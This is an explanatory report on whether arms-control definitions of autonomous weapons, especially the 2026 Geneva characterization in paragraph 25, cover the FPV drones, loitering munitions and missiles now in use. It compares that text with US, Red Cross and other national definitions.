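# Do arms control definitions of autonomous weapons match the weapons in use?

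## How a weapon comes to hit a target, and why the definition matters

Most definitions that governments and lawyers use describe an autonomous weapon as one that can select a target and attack it without further action by a person. States have discussed limits on such weapons in Geneva since 2014, and in September 2026 they agreed on a working description of them. By then, both sides in the Russia-Ukraine war were flying large numbers of cheap drones that do some of the targeting themselves. Whether the description covers those drones depends on how they attack.

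Suppose a pilot steering a small drone through its camera marks a vehicle on the screen, and the radio link then fails. The drone flies on alone and hits the vehicle. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video of a similar attack by a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, usually single-use drone that a pilot flies through its camera. The signal drops several times early on. A message then shows that the drone is waiting for its pilot to confirm a target. Six seconds later the display changes from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flies to the locked point with no more input.

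Whether that drone was an autonomous weapon depends on which parts of the attack the machine did, and on which of those parts a definition counts. No one was steering at the moment of impact, and with the link down no one could have called the drone back. But a person had picked that vehicle, and the software may have done little. The War Zone's *Automated terminal attack capability appears to be making its way* treated the claims made for similar footage as overblown. According to the article, the videos showed an autopilot holding the drone on course after the link had degraded or broken, perhaps with some automated guidance as well.

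### The steps of an attack

Soldiers divide an attack into a sequence of steps that they often call a "kill chain", according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. The number of steps varies between manuals, but six are enough for definitions: search, detect, identify, select, approach and strike.

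A person can search for targets by watching a video feed, and a radar can search by sweeping the sky. Detection means noticing something that stands out from its surroundings, such as a hot engine or a radar signal. Identification means working out what the object is, such as a tank rather than a tractor. Analysts once did this by eye, but software now does some of it. Selection is the choice to attack that object rather than another one, or none. During the approach, a pilot or autopilot guides the weapon to the object, and in the strike the weapon applies force to it.

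Selection is the most complex of the six. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, traced it through NATO's planning doctrine and found that it is spread across several steps. Political leaders decide which kinds of target are permissible. Staffs then gather information on individual candidates, review whether each is a lawful objective, rank the ones that pass and approve some of them. Just before firing, the crew must confirm that the object in front of them is the target on the list. Sari argues that a machine could in principle take over any of these tasks, and that existing systems take over some of them but never all. Even a weapon that searches for targets on its own is therefore searching within a category that a person chose earlier. "Select" can mean choosing that category or picking out an individual target within it, and a weapon can do the second without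 the first.

Software can also help find and select targets without being a weapon. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for a person but does not release any weapon itself. *What are LAWS?*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives the example of a vision system that points out objects to an operator but cannot respond to them.

### Five weapons, and who does what

The table places five types of weapon on the chain and shows who handles the individual target. It leaves out the earlier choice of target category, which people make in every row.

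| Weapon | Search and detect | Identify | Select | Approach | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted FPV drone | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Person | Person | Person | Person, then machine | Machine |
| Fire-and-forget missile | Person, with sensors | Person | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Loitering munition that searches for a target profile | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
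| Swarm | Either | Either | Either | Machines | Machines |

The operator of an ordinary FPV drone in effect drives an explosive into the target, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. The operator steers by radio, so jamming that cuts the link leaves the drone useless. One way to counter jamming is terminal guidance, in which the drone steers itself for the last part of the flight. With one such product, from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, the pilot selects a target through the camera and the drone completes the flight by itself, the Christian Science Monitor reported.

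Weapons that guide themselves to a target chosen by an operator are much older than FPV drones. A fire-and-forget missile does this with no help after launch. CNAS traces the American line of such weapons back to Fido, an air-dropped torpedo that steered toward the sound of German submarines and was first used in combat in May 1943. The heat-seeking missiles of the 1950s also worked this way, so anyone who calls an FPV drone with terminal guidance autonomous has to explain why those missiles were not.

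A loitering munition is an explosive drone that can wait or search over an area before it strikes. Some types leave the choice of target to a person. Others search for a target profile, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as a generalized set of sensor characteristics, such as the shape of a type of military vehicle or its infrared or radar signature. Sari's example is the Israeli Harpy. Its crew launches it into a chosen area, where it looks for radar emissions, compares each one with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without human approval. The crew knows what kind of target the Harpy will hit, but not which one, when or exactly where. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) treat this ignorance as the core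 problem with autonomous weapons.

CNAS distinguishes the missile from the searching munition by the order of events. A person chooses the missile's target before activating it, whereas the searching munition selects its own target after a person activates it. The rule is helpful, but some weapons don't fit it cleanly. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s flew toward a particular ship that its crew intended to hit. If it found nothing on arrival, it searched the area that the ship could have reached since launch. Sari notes that a homing missile becomes more like a searching weapon as its users widen the area in which the seeker may lock on to any member of a class of targets.

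The swarm is in the table's last row because the word describes how drones share information and divide tasks, but not who picks the targets. A pilot could mark every target for a swarm, which would put it beside the drone with terminal guidance. Small Wars Journal (2026) commented on a Ukrainian test at the other extreme, in which ten drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck without human involvement in the final decision. The claim comes from a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

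### Flying is not targeting, and supervising is not deciding

Much of what makes a drone look independent is unrelated to its choice of target. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026), citing a ministry's account, reports that Ukraine's long-range strike drones find their position when satellite signals are jammed by comparing the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images. This automates flight, but in the last phase software also analyzes live video to identify military equipment, which extends the automation to targeting.

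Most definitions are based only on targeting. The ICRC holds that autonomy in navigation, or in "locking on" to a target that someone has already defined, does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. A cruise missile that flies itself across a country to fixed coordinates is not autonomous by this test, because it does not select its target. CAPTOR, an American naval mine from 1979, stayed anchored to the sea floor but counts as autonomous because it could detect a submarine, classify it by its sound and release a torpedo at it with no one involved.

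The operator's role in targeting also varies. A person is "in the loop" when the weapon performs a step and then waits for that person to act before it continues, so it does not fire if the person does nothing. A person is "on the loop", or supervising, when the weapon can sense, decide and act by itself while someone watches, so it fires unless that person aborts. The American Patriot and Aegis air defence systems have supervised automatic modes for missile raids too large for human operators to handle. According to the ICRC, a human operator supervises almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Under the ICRC's definition, then, a supervised weapon can still be autonomous.

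Supervision of a distant drone also needs a working link. The pilot in the opening case was in the loop until the vehicle was marked, and might have supervised the rest of the flight if the radio had held, but after the jamming nobody was in the loop or on it. Boulanin and colleagues list supervision as one of three ways to keep control over a weapon. The other two, which do not depend on a radio, are limits on the weapon itself (its target types, its area, its time in operation) and limits on the surroundings, such as keeping civilians out.

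### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs all of these weapons whatever anyone calls them, and three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives, not civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians, including verifying that the target is a military objective.

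A pilot who marks a vehicle should verify it before the attack. When a crew should verify the target of a searching munition is much less clear, because there is no particular vehicle to verify at launch. The ICRC answers that commanders must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, which is possible only under tight limits. Sari disagrees, arguing that the duty applies to the actual object under attack and so cannot be fully met until the weapon has found that object. If he is right, the machine or a person still connected to it must do some of the checking. The disagreement arises only for weapons that find their own targets, which is one reason lawyers want to know which weapons belong in that group.

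### The forum, and what a definition does there

The main forum for these talks is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty. According to UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, the prohibitions and restrictions are in its five protocols, one of which bans blinding lasers. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

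In 2013 the parties agreed to hold expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties, later took over the work. In 2023 the parties gave it a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The GGE adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 contains the working description, which the group calls a characterization because it is not a final legal definition.

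States have not yet decided what kind of instrument will contain the characterization. In November 2026 a conference of the parties failed to authorize negotiations on a binding treaty, with the United States and Russia among the opponents, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding its legal force. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and that the parties agreed on "elaborate".

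An arms control definition determines which weapons the later prohibitions and duties apply to. A weapon that meets the definition may still be lawful. The ICRC, for instance, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, but only to restrict the rest. A weapon outside the definition is exempt from the new rules but still subject to IHL. Governments bargain over the wording because that exemption can matter a great deal.

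The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 shows how a treaty's definitions can determine which weapons it bans. States negotiated it outside the CCW, whose own parties spent nearly seven weeks on cluster munitions that year without agreeing on a text. Article 1, in the text published by the UK government, forbids parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions. Article 2, as reproduced in *Definitions of cluster munition, explosive bomblet etc* (2010), a schedule in British law, defines a cluster munition as one that releases explosive submunitions of less than 20 kilograms each. One of its exceptions, given in full in Justice Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014), excludes any munition that contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single object, and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation.

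The American CBU-105, as CNAS describes it, released 40 small submunitions over a group of vehicles, and each could pick out and attack an armoured vehicle by itself. That number is enough to disqualify it from the treaty's exception. A munition with nine heavier submunitions, the same sensors and the required safety features would not legally be a cluster munition. The treaty's stated reason for the exception is to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger from unexploded submunitions. A sensor that finds its own target therefore helps exempt a weapon from the treaty's ban, although the same ability brings a weapon within the scope of the talks on autonomous weapons.

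## The wording agreed in Geneva in 2026

Paragraph 25 combines a general description with an exception, as the definition of a cluster munition does. Its opening sentence, which diplomats call the chapeau, describes a LAWS. Subparagraph (a) deals with the choices people make about targets and contains the exception. Subparagraph (b) deals with attacks that kill nobody, and (c) keeps the wording open to revision. The paragraph appears in the final report, which UNODA (2026) lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

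### The opening sentence

The adopted introductory text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...", as quoted in Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL:Talk!. The parts might be a warhead, a camera and a computer running recognition software, and they need not be on the same aircraft. Brazil and Pakistan accepted nearly identical wording on the understanding that it covers components in separate places, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a series of unofficial, machine-generated transcripts.

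The combination must be "capable of" three functions, so the test is what the system can do. On a literal reading, it doesn't matter which mode the crew is using. An air defence battery with an automatic mode would have the capability even if its operators approved every shot. Czechia anticipated this and asked the group to avoid readings that would automatically include air and missile defences or the active protection systems on vehicles.

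The three functions are identifying, selecting and engaging a target. A system must be capable of all three, because the text joins them with "and". According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August, Italy told the group it understood the text this way, and France said a system with autonomy in only one part of the targeting would not be covered. The chapeau does not define the three verbs. South Africa wanted it to say "positively identify", which would have added a requirement of certainty and reliability. The adopted sentence omits "positively", so a weapon with poor recognition software can still qualify.

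The system must also be able to engage the target "in a way that results in loss of life". The words "is capable of" apply to this phrase too, so a weapon that could kill meets this condition even before it has been fired. States argued hard over whether to mention death here, mainly because many weapons are aimed at machines.

Lastly, the system must be capable of all this "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Programmers and commanders who chose the target categories are not operating the weapon during the attack, so their earlier work does not count as intervention. A supervisor who watches and could abort the attack is a harder case, but a weapon that would fire if its supervisor did nothing seems to meet the test, because the test is capability.

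### Choices about targets

Every weapon depends on some human choice about targets. Without subparagraph (a), a government could argue that any such choice excludes its weapon from the characterization. The subparagraph specifies which choices affect whether a weapon falls under the characterization.

Mexico read out the draft on 31 August while proposing changes to another part of it. Under the draft, a system still meets the characterization if a person "designs, programs, or otherwise determines a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". The Harpy's library of hostile radar signatures is such a set. *Target Selection by Machines*, an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, lists decisions that people make before any launch, none of which would exempt a weapon under the draft. They choose the criteria for a category of targets, the profile that the system will match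 against, and how confident a match must be. The United States called the words "or characteristics thereof" unclear and redundant, but the chair was still quoting them hours before the group adopted the report.

The next sentence sets out an exclusion. In the version that Italy endorsed on 31 August, a system is not a LAWS when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets" that it will engage. A pilot who marks one vehicle on a screen has determined a specific target. The meaning of "specific group" is much less clear, and it matters most for munitions that search an area.

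The chapeau and the exclusion sentence apply different kinds of test. The chapeau is about what a system can do, which stays the same from one attack to the next, while the exclusion depends on what people did in a particular attack. A loitering munition that can search for radars by itself might therefore count as a LAWS when its crew sends it to search, but not when the crew assigns it one known radar. Czechia was comfortable with this, and told the group that how people and machine divide the work in a given operation matters as well as the system's architecture.

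### A disputed phrase about timing

On the afternoon of 31 August, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, added "and the moment of engagement" to the end of the exclusion sentence. With that addition, a weapon would be excluded from the characterization only if people had determined both its target and when it would strike.

Brazil proposed the idea, and Ireland supported it because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates. In den Bosch said the addition was meant for systems that lie dormant for a long time after people have set their targets. Pakistan called it the most important improvement in the draft. Türkiye opposed it because the characterization would now cover loitering munitions and fire-and-forget systems, which time their own strikes even when a person has chosen the target. Singapore pointed out that nobody can fix the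 exact moment an ordinary missile or torpedo strikes either, because the target moves.

The United Kingdom suggested replacing "moment" with "circumstances", which Brazil also preferred. The United States suggested "the timing of the attack". In den Bosch closed the day with both options still under consideration. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he asked delegates that day not to discuss paragraph 25 because it might still change.

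The transcripts do not show whether any of these phrases survived. Two details from the final day suggest, but do not prove, that the group dropped the addition. In den Bosch explained the exclusion sentence at some length without mentioning timing, and Türkiye, which had called the sentence "dear to our heart", said it was ready to join the consensus. If the phrase did survive, the exclusion is much narrower than its words about targets suggest, and some munitions sent against a single known target would count as LAWS.

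### Attacks that kill nobody, and later revisions

Under subparagraph (b) of that week's drafts, a weapon still counts as a LAWS when someone uses it to injure people or to damage or destroy objects without loss of life. An autonomous munition that hits an empty tank is covered, provided it could have killed a crew. In den Bosch repeatedly told delegates to read (b) and the chapeau as a package. The chapeau mentioned death, as some states wanted, while (b) was meant to assure the others that a weapon would not fall outside the definition because a particular strike killed no one.

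Cameroon said subparagraph (c), which concerns the status of the paragraph itself, recognizes that states can re-examine and change the characterization. Türkiye said it leaves the text "without prejudice to future understandings".

### How the wording changed

At the group's second session of 2024, In den Bosch introduced a "rolling text", a draft that he kept revising. The side-by-side comparison below shows the main changes to the chapeau.

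| Version | How the parts belong together | Link to the functions | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "integrated combination" | "enable the system to" | "identify and/or select", and engage |
| December 2025 | "functionally integrated combination" | "can" | identify, select and engage |
| June 2026 | "functionally integrated technological components" | "can" | identify, select and engage |
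| 31 August 2026 | components "that operate together" | "to" | identify, select and engage "with lethal force" |
| Adopted text | components "operating together" | "is capable of" | identifying, selecting and engaging "in a way that results in loss of life" |

The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, quotes the November 2024 version and says the group had provisionally reached consensus on it. Because that version used "and/or", a weapon could qualify by doing only one of the first two functions, identifying or selecting a target, before engaging it. For example, if a soldier identified a column of tanks and a munition picked which tank to hit, the munition would have met the 2024 wording because it selected and engaged a target, even though it had not identified anything.

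That example no longer fitted the description by the end of 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) shows that the chair reissued the whole text on 12 May 2025 and revised the part on characterization again in early September, when he also circulated a note on the critical functions. In the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, "and/or" had become "and". That change probably removed more weapons from the description than any other, because it excluded any system that depends on a person for even one of the three functions.

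The December draft also came with a warning that no part of it had consensus until the whole text did. In den Bosch went through his changes with observers in an online meeting on 28 January 2026, as Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. Observers include states outside the convention, international organizations and campaign groups.

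The next version, dated 5 June 2026, became the basis of the draft final report. As quoted by Sari (2026), it used "functionally integrated" to describe the technological components instead of the combination as a whole. Mexico valued the phrase because it showed that a system need not be a single physical unit. The United States said the phrase "really doesn't work for us" and wanted the text to say that the system, rather than its individual components, performs the functions. On 31 August, In den Bosch replaced the phrase with "operate together", which he considered equivalent. Sari doubts that the two phrases mean the same thing, and the difference matters for networks of sensors and launchers.

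The same redraft dropped the word "can". Ireland objected that "operate together to" identify a target might refer to what the components were designed to do, rather than what they could do in practice. Britain, Russia, Pakistan and the United States also asked for "can" or similar wording, while India was content with "to". The adopted wording, "is capable of", refers to capability more clearly than any earlier version did.

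The wording about death, by contrast, moved toward the result of an attack. The chair, In den Bosch, had proposed "with lethal force" and said he needed the phrase to get consensus. Panama and several others replied that international humanitarian law does not define lethal force. Russia suggested "with lethal consequences". In den Bosch was reluctant because nobody knows the consequences until after the weapon is used, but the adopted phrase is closer to Russia's suggestion than to his own. He then had to explain how a characterization could mention a result without requiring that it occur.

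### What the chair put on record

He did so on 4 September. Before adoption, In den Bosch convened a formal meeting to record what he called the understandings on which the group had proceeded. The United Nations transcript includes his full statement.

He said first that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement, so a system need not have killed anyone to be a LAWS. The system's design purpose and primary function are irrelevant. The group had considered proposals based on those criteria but had not adopted them.

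He then explained "specific group of targets" as a grouping that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category or class of targets does not qualify, so a system that itself works out which objects within a class to identify, select and engage is not excluded from the definition just because people chose the class. By this reading, a crew has determined a specific group if it orders a munition to attack the six vehicles it has just seen at a crossroads, but not if it orders the munition to attack any armoured vehicle in a valley.

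The weight of such a statement is uncertain. The GGE's report is not a treaty, so the rules for interpreting treaties don't apply to it directly, but they would matter if a later protocol copied the wording. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, lawyers must start with the ordinary meaning of a treaty's terms in their context. They may turn to the preparatory work to confirm that meaning, or to settle it when the text remains ambiguous. The chair's statement would be good evidence at that stage, because he made it in a formal meeting before the group adopted the text, and no delegation contradicted him there. But none endorsed his reading there either, and a chair cannot bind the participating states.

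His point about capability would stand without the statement. The words are in the adopted text, and the record of 31 August shows him turning down a Chinese proposal to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". He reminded China that armies had found the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun to be an excellent anti-tank weapon. (India had favoured "designed to" as well.)

In den Bosch's reading of "specific group of targets" relies much more on his own statement. Bangladesh had warned that the phrase could let a system pick individual targets within a broader category. Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia preferred "group of specific targets", and Mexico wanted to delete "group of". In den Bosch kept his version, arguing that "group of specific targets" would treat each member as an individual target and make the word "group" pointless. Many delegations had asked him to change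 the phrase, and he explained it only orally. His explanation would have been much harder to dispute if he had put it in the text.

Türkiye was the only delegation to speak after him. It said at the start that it would not discuss paragraph 25, and most of its statement concerned other parts of the report. It was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and did not alter existing ones. It took the word "must" throughout the report to reflect only the duties that each state already had. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that requires legal reviews of new weapons, and it did not accept that the formulations reflected settled customary law. It also did not accept that the references to control and human judgment required constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

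Türkiye returned to paragraph 25 in one sentence, calling the characterization descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. It did not dispute the chair's account of a specific group, but the reservation leaves it free to do so later. It had told the group on 31 August that it could discuss refinements only if the exclusion remained "in full". Türkiye also said it regarded the whole report as a technical reference, so it is unlikely to feel bound by an oral explanation of one phrase. It asked the chair to place its statement on the record and publish it on the convention's website, and he agreed, so the statement will be available alongside the chair's understandings if anyone later cites them as preparatory work.

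### A description with no rules attached

The agreed text is not law. In den Bosch told delegates on 31 August that they were not making a legally binding instrument, and France and Portugal repeated three days later that the text was not a treaty. The characterization and the other agreed elements, on IHL, human control and accountability, are material for an instrument that does not exist yet. A state that fields a weapon matching every clause of paragraph 25 has the same legal duties as it had before September 2026.

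Even so, many governments wanted to build on the text. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreement as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The following week, In den Bosch presented the two recommendations in the group's report to a preparatory committee, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They were that states should endorse the elements at their Review Conference in November, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the group would continue. Austria told the committee that the result was well below its expectations and complained of fundamental changes that a few delegations had demanded at the last minute, but it still wanted the elements to become the basis for negotiations. Campaigners reached much the same view in Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on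 Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

Fifty states led by Ireland, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, put forward the most detailed plan. They proposed 25 days of negotiations over three sessions in 2027 to produce a draft protocol for that year's annual meeting, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Under that plan, paragraph 25 could have become the scope clause of a treaty within about a year.

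Russia, the United States and Israel were the most prominent opponents. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Those figures come from an advocate, but the size of the Irish-led group leaves little doubt that the opponents were outnumbered. Russia had told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, that states should choose their own forms of human control, and that the GGE should remain a forum for discussion. The United States largely preferred to leave controls to individual states, in line with IHL. Türkiye had said on 4 September that the group's work should not become a step toward a legally binding instrument. The United Kingdom welcomed the GGE's report but did not support the Irish-led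 statement.

The Review Conference opened on 16 November, and Russia held up proceedings that day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference ended just before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November, after an all-night session. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), again citing the Guardian, attributes the failure of the negotiating mandate to Russia.

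Under the new mandate, states are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Guardian noted that this instrument might carry no legal obligations. Løvold adds that its content is unclear, and that a later CCW meeting would have to agree before it could become a binding protocol. Subparagraph (c) allows the characterization to be revised in the meantime, so any party may ask to reopen the wording when the group resumes in 2027, and any other party can block the change.

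## National definitions and where each draws the line

If the parties reopen the characterization in 2027, their delegates will argue from their governments' existing definitions, which differ even on old weapons. The Israeli Harpy, which searches an area for radars and attacks one without human approval, fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon but not the one France gave in 2016. France described autonomous weapons as systems that did not yet exist, so its definition excluded every weapon that existed at the time.

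*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve official definitions from ten states, the ICRC and NATO. Autonomy is central to all twelve, but the conditions attached to it vary widely. Some require only that the machine picks its own target, a low threshold that many existing weapons meet. Others also require that the machine can learn, that it understands its commander's purpose, or that nobody can stop it, and each extra condition raises the threshold. The documents date from 2012 to 2020, and at least five of the twelve states and organisations have since changed their wording or position.

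### The American definition and its second class

Ashton Carter, then US deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive is internal policy and binds only the Pentagon. The January 2023 edition, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. The main criterion is whether the weapon selects its own targets, and it doesn't have to learn, adapt or be lethal. Even the Harpy, a design from the early 1990s, arguably meets this definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

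The Pentagon's definition expressly includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator can override but which can attack without further input. A Patriot battery in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon even while its crew is monitoring it. Taddeo and Blanchard think the Pentagon is right to include supervised weapons. They argue that automation makes human intervention unnecessary but doesn't make human control impossible, so automation and human control should not be defined as opposites.

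The directive also has a separate class of semi-autonomous weapons, which are "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and provide terminal guidance, but the operator must decide which targets to attack. Because terminal guidance is permitted, drones that lock on to a target marked by a pilot seem to belong in this class.

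Fire-and-forget missiles belong there too, including some that lock on only after launch. The crew picks a ship, the missile flies toward it, and near the end the seeker switches on and searches its "acquisition basket", the region it can sense at that moment. If the chosen ship is the only one in the basket, there is no selection to make. If a second ship has sailed in, the missile may home in on the wrong one, and it is then selecting a target in the ordinary sense. The directive relies on the crew's tactics and procedures, which must "maximize the probability" that the basket holds only the selected targets. The classification therefore depends partly on how crews use the missile, so one that easily fits the class when fired at a lone ship in open ocean may not fit when fired into a crowded strait.

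The directive also defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select targets, but a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to engage only targets that an operator selects. A weapon that can select targets but is not intended to do so fits both definitions. The directive treats a weapon with both modes of operation as autonomous, but its flow chart exempts from special review any weapon "only intended to be used" as semi-autonomous. Just Security gives a possible example, the Altius drone made by the American company Anduril. The company has marketed it as a drone that can complete a mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack. On that account, the drone is semi-autonomous because of how it is meant to be used. The opening sentence of paragraph 25 leaves less room for classifying a weapon by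 its intended use, since its test is only what a system can do.

### What counts as a specific group

The first edition of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) used the phrase "specific target groups" without defining it. The 2023 edition defines a specific target group as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla. A general class of targets, or a type such as one model of tank, does not qualify.

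In den Bosch drew almost the same distinction in Geneva when he explained the exclusion sentence. The Pentagon put the distinction in a glossary, while the GGE relied on his oral statement as chair.

Even the written definition does not settle every case. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade launching a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The drones could search the area for individual tanks, but it is unclear whether these would still be the group that a person selected, or whether the drones could tell which tanks had belonged to it. The directive does not specify how cohesive a group must be or how long a selection lasts, so a commander who wants a weapon to count as semi-autonomous has a reason to interpret both requirements broadly.

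The other changes to the definitions in 2023 were smaller. "Human operator" became "operator", but the glossary still defines an operator as a person, so the term does not cover software. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the new edition did not radically change the policy and was an inadequate response to the risks.

The Pentagon also changed its definition of "target selection" from the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, in 2012, to the "identification" of a target for engagement, in 2023. The change is relevant to an old objection by the scholar Heather Roff, repeated by Taddeo and Blanchard, that "select" may or may not include detecting the target. If it does not, readers may assume that a person does the detecting and overlook the ethical and technical problems of machine detection. "Identification" is closer to what a sensor and its software do, but the new definition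 still does not mention detection.

### A low threshold with modest consequences

The Pentagon reviews weapons that meet its definition rather than banning them. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. They check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human in the loop. That phrase never appears in Pentagon policy, as the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out before the 2023 revision in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

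Many weapons are exempt from the review, including semi-autonomous weapons. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks and target equipment, not people. The 2023 edition adds an exemption for supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles. A Patriot battery, which is autonomous under the definition, can therefore be exempt from the review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

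The Department of Defense does not apply the directive to mines, cyber capabilities, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator guides by hand. A self-targeting naval mine like CAPTOR is therefore exempt, even though it would meet the definition as written.

The wording may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It called for faster adoption of AI in national security, but also for systems that respect the chain of command. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a rapid rewrite sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment over the use of force. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, the day before the GGE adopted paragraph 25. That week,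 the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* still treated the update as a future opportunity.

Bondar and Mande want that update to broaden the definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the American test is about a function, selecting and engaging targets, not a physical object. Officials nonetheless tend to apply it to the drone itself. Bondar and Mande would extend it to any "agent", including software that assigns targets to drones and directs the attack. This follows from the directive's logic, since software that picks a target and orders a strike has selected the target wherever it runs. The broader definition would also bring under weapons policy much command software that armies now buy and test as something other than weapons.

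### The Red Cross and other low thresholds

The ICRC's 2016 definition, as Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce it, covers "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions", meaning that it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Selecting included searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, which answers Roff's objection to the American text. Attacking included neutralizing, damaging or destroying the target. The ICRC now refers to a weapon that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention, which is much the same test.

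The ICRC has no semi-autonomous class, but its rule on "locking on" excludes homing missiles fired at a chosen target from its definition of autonomous weapons. In practice, it differs from the Pentagon in wanting new legal limits on autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wants its own officials to review most of them.

Switzerland set an even lower threshold. Its definition covers weapons that can perform tasks governed by international humanitarian law "in partial or full replacement of a human". Because of the word "partial", the definition could include a weapon that identifies targets by itself but leaves the choice to a soldier.

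Taddeo and Blanchard's own definition is similarly broad. They offer it as value-neutral ground for the debate. Among other conditions, it requires that a machine be able to "identify, select or attack" a target without another agent's intervention. Because of the "or", a weapon that performs only the attack by itself could qualify. That would probably include a fire-and-forget missile whose target a pilot chose, which the Pentagon, the ICRC and paragraph 25 all leave out. States that own thousands of such missiles are unlikely to accept the definition as neutral.

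### Definitions that few weapons can meet

British doctrine from 2011 to 2018 required an autonomous system to be capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". A British statement to the CCW in 2016 added that the machine would need to understand what its commander wanted and, more importantly, why. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, from the US Air Force's Air University, found the American definition more realistic because the British one seemed to require self-awareness bordering on general AI.

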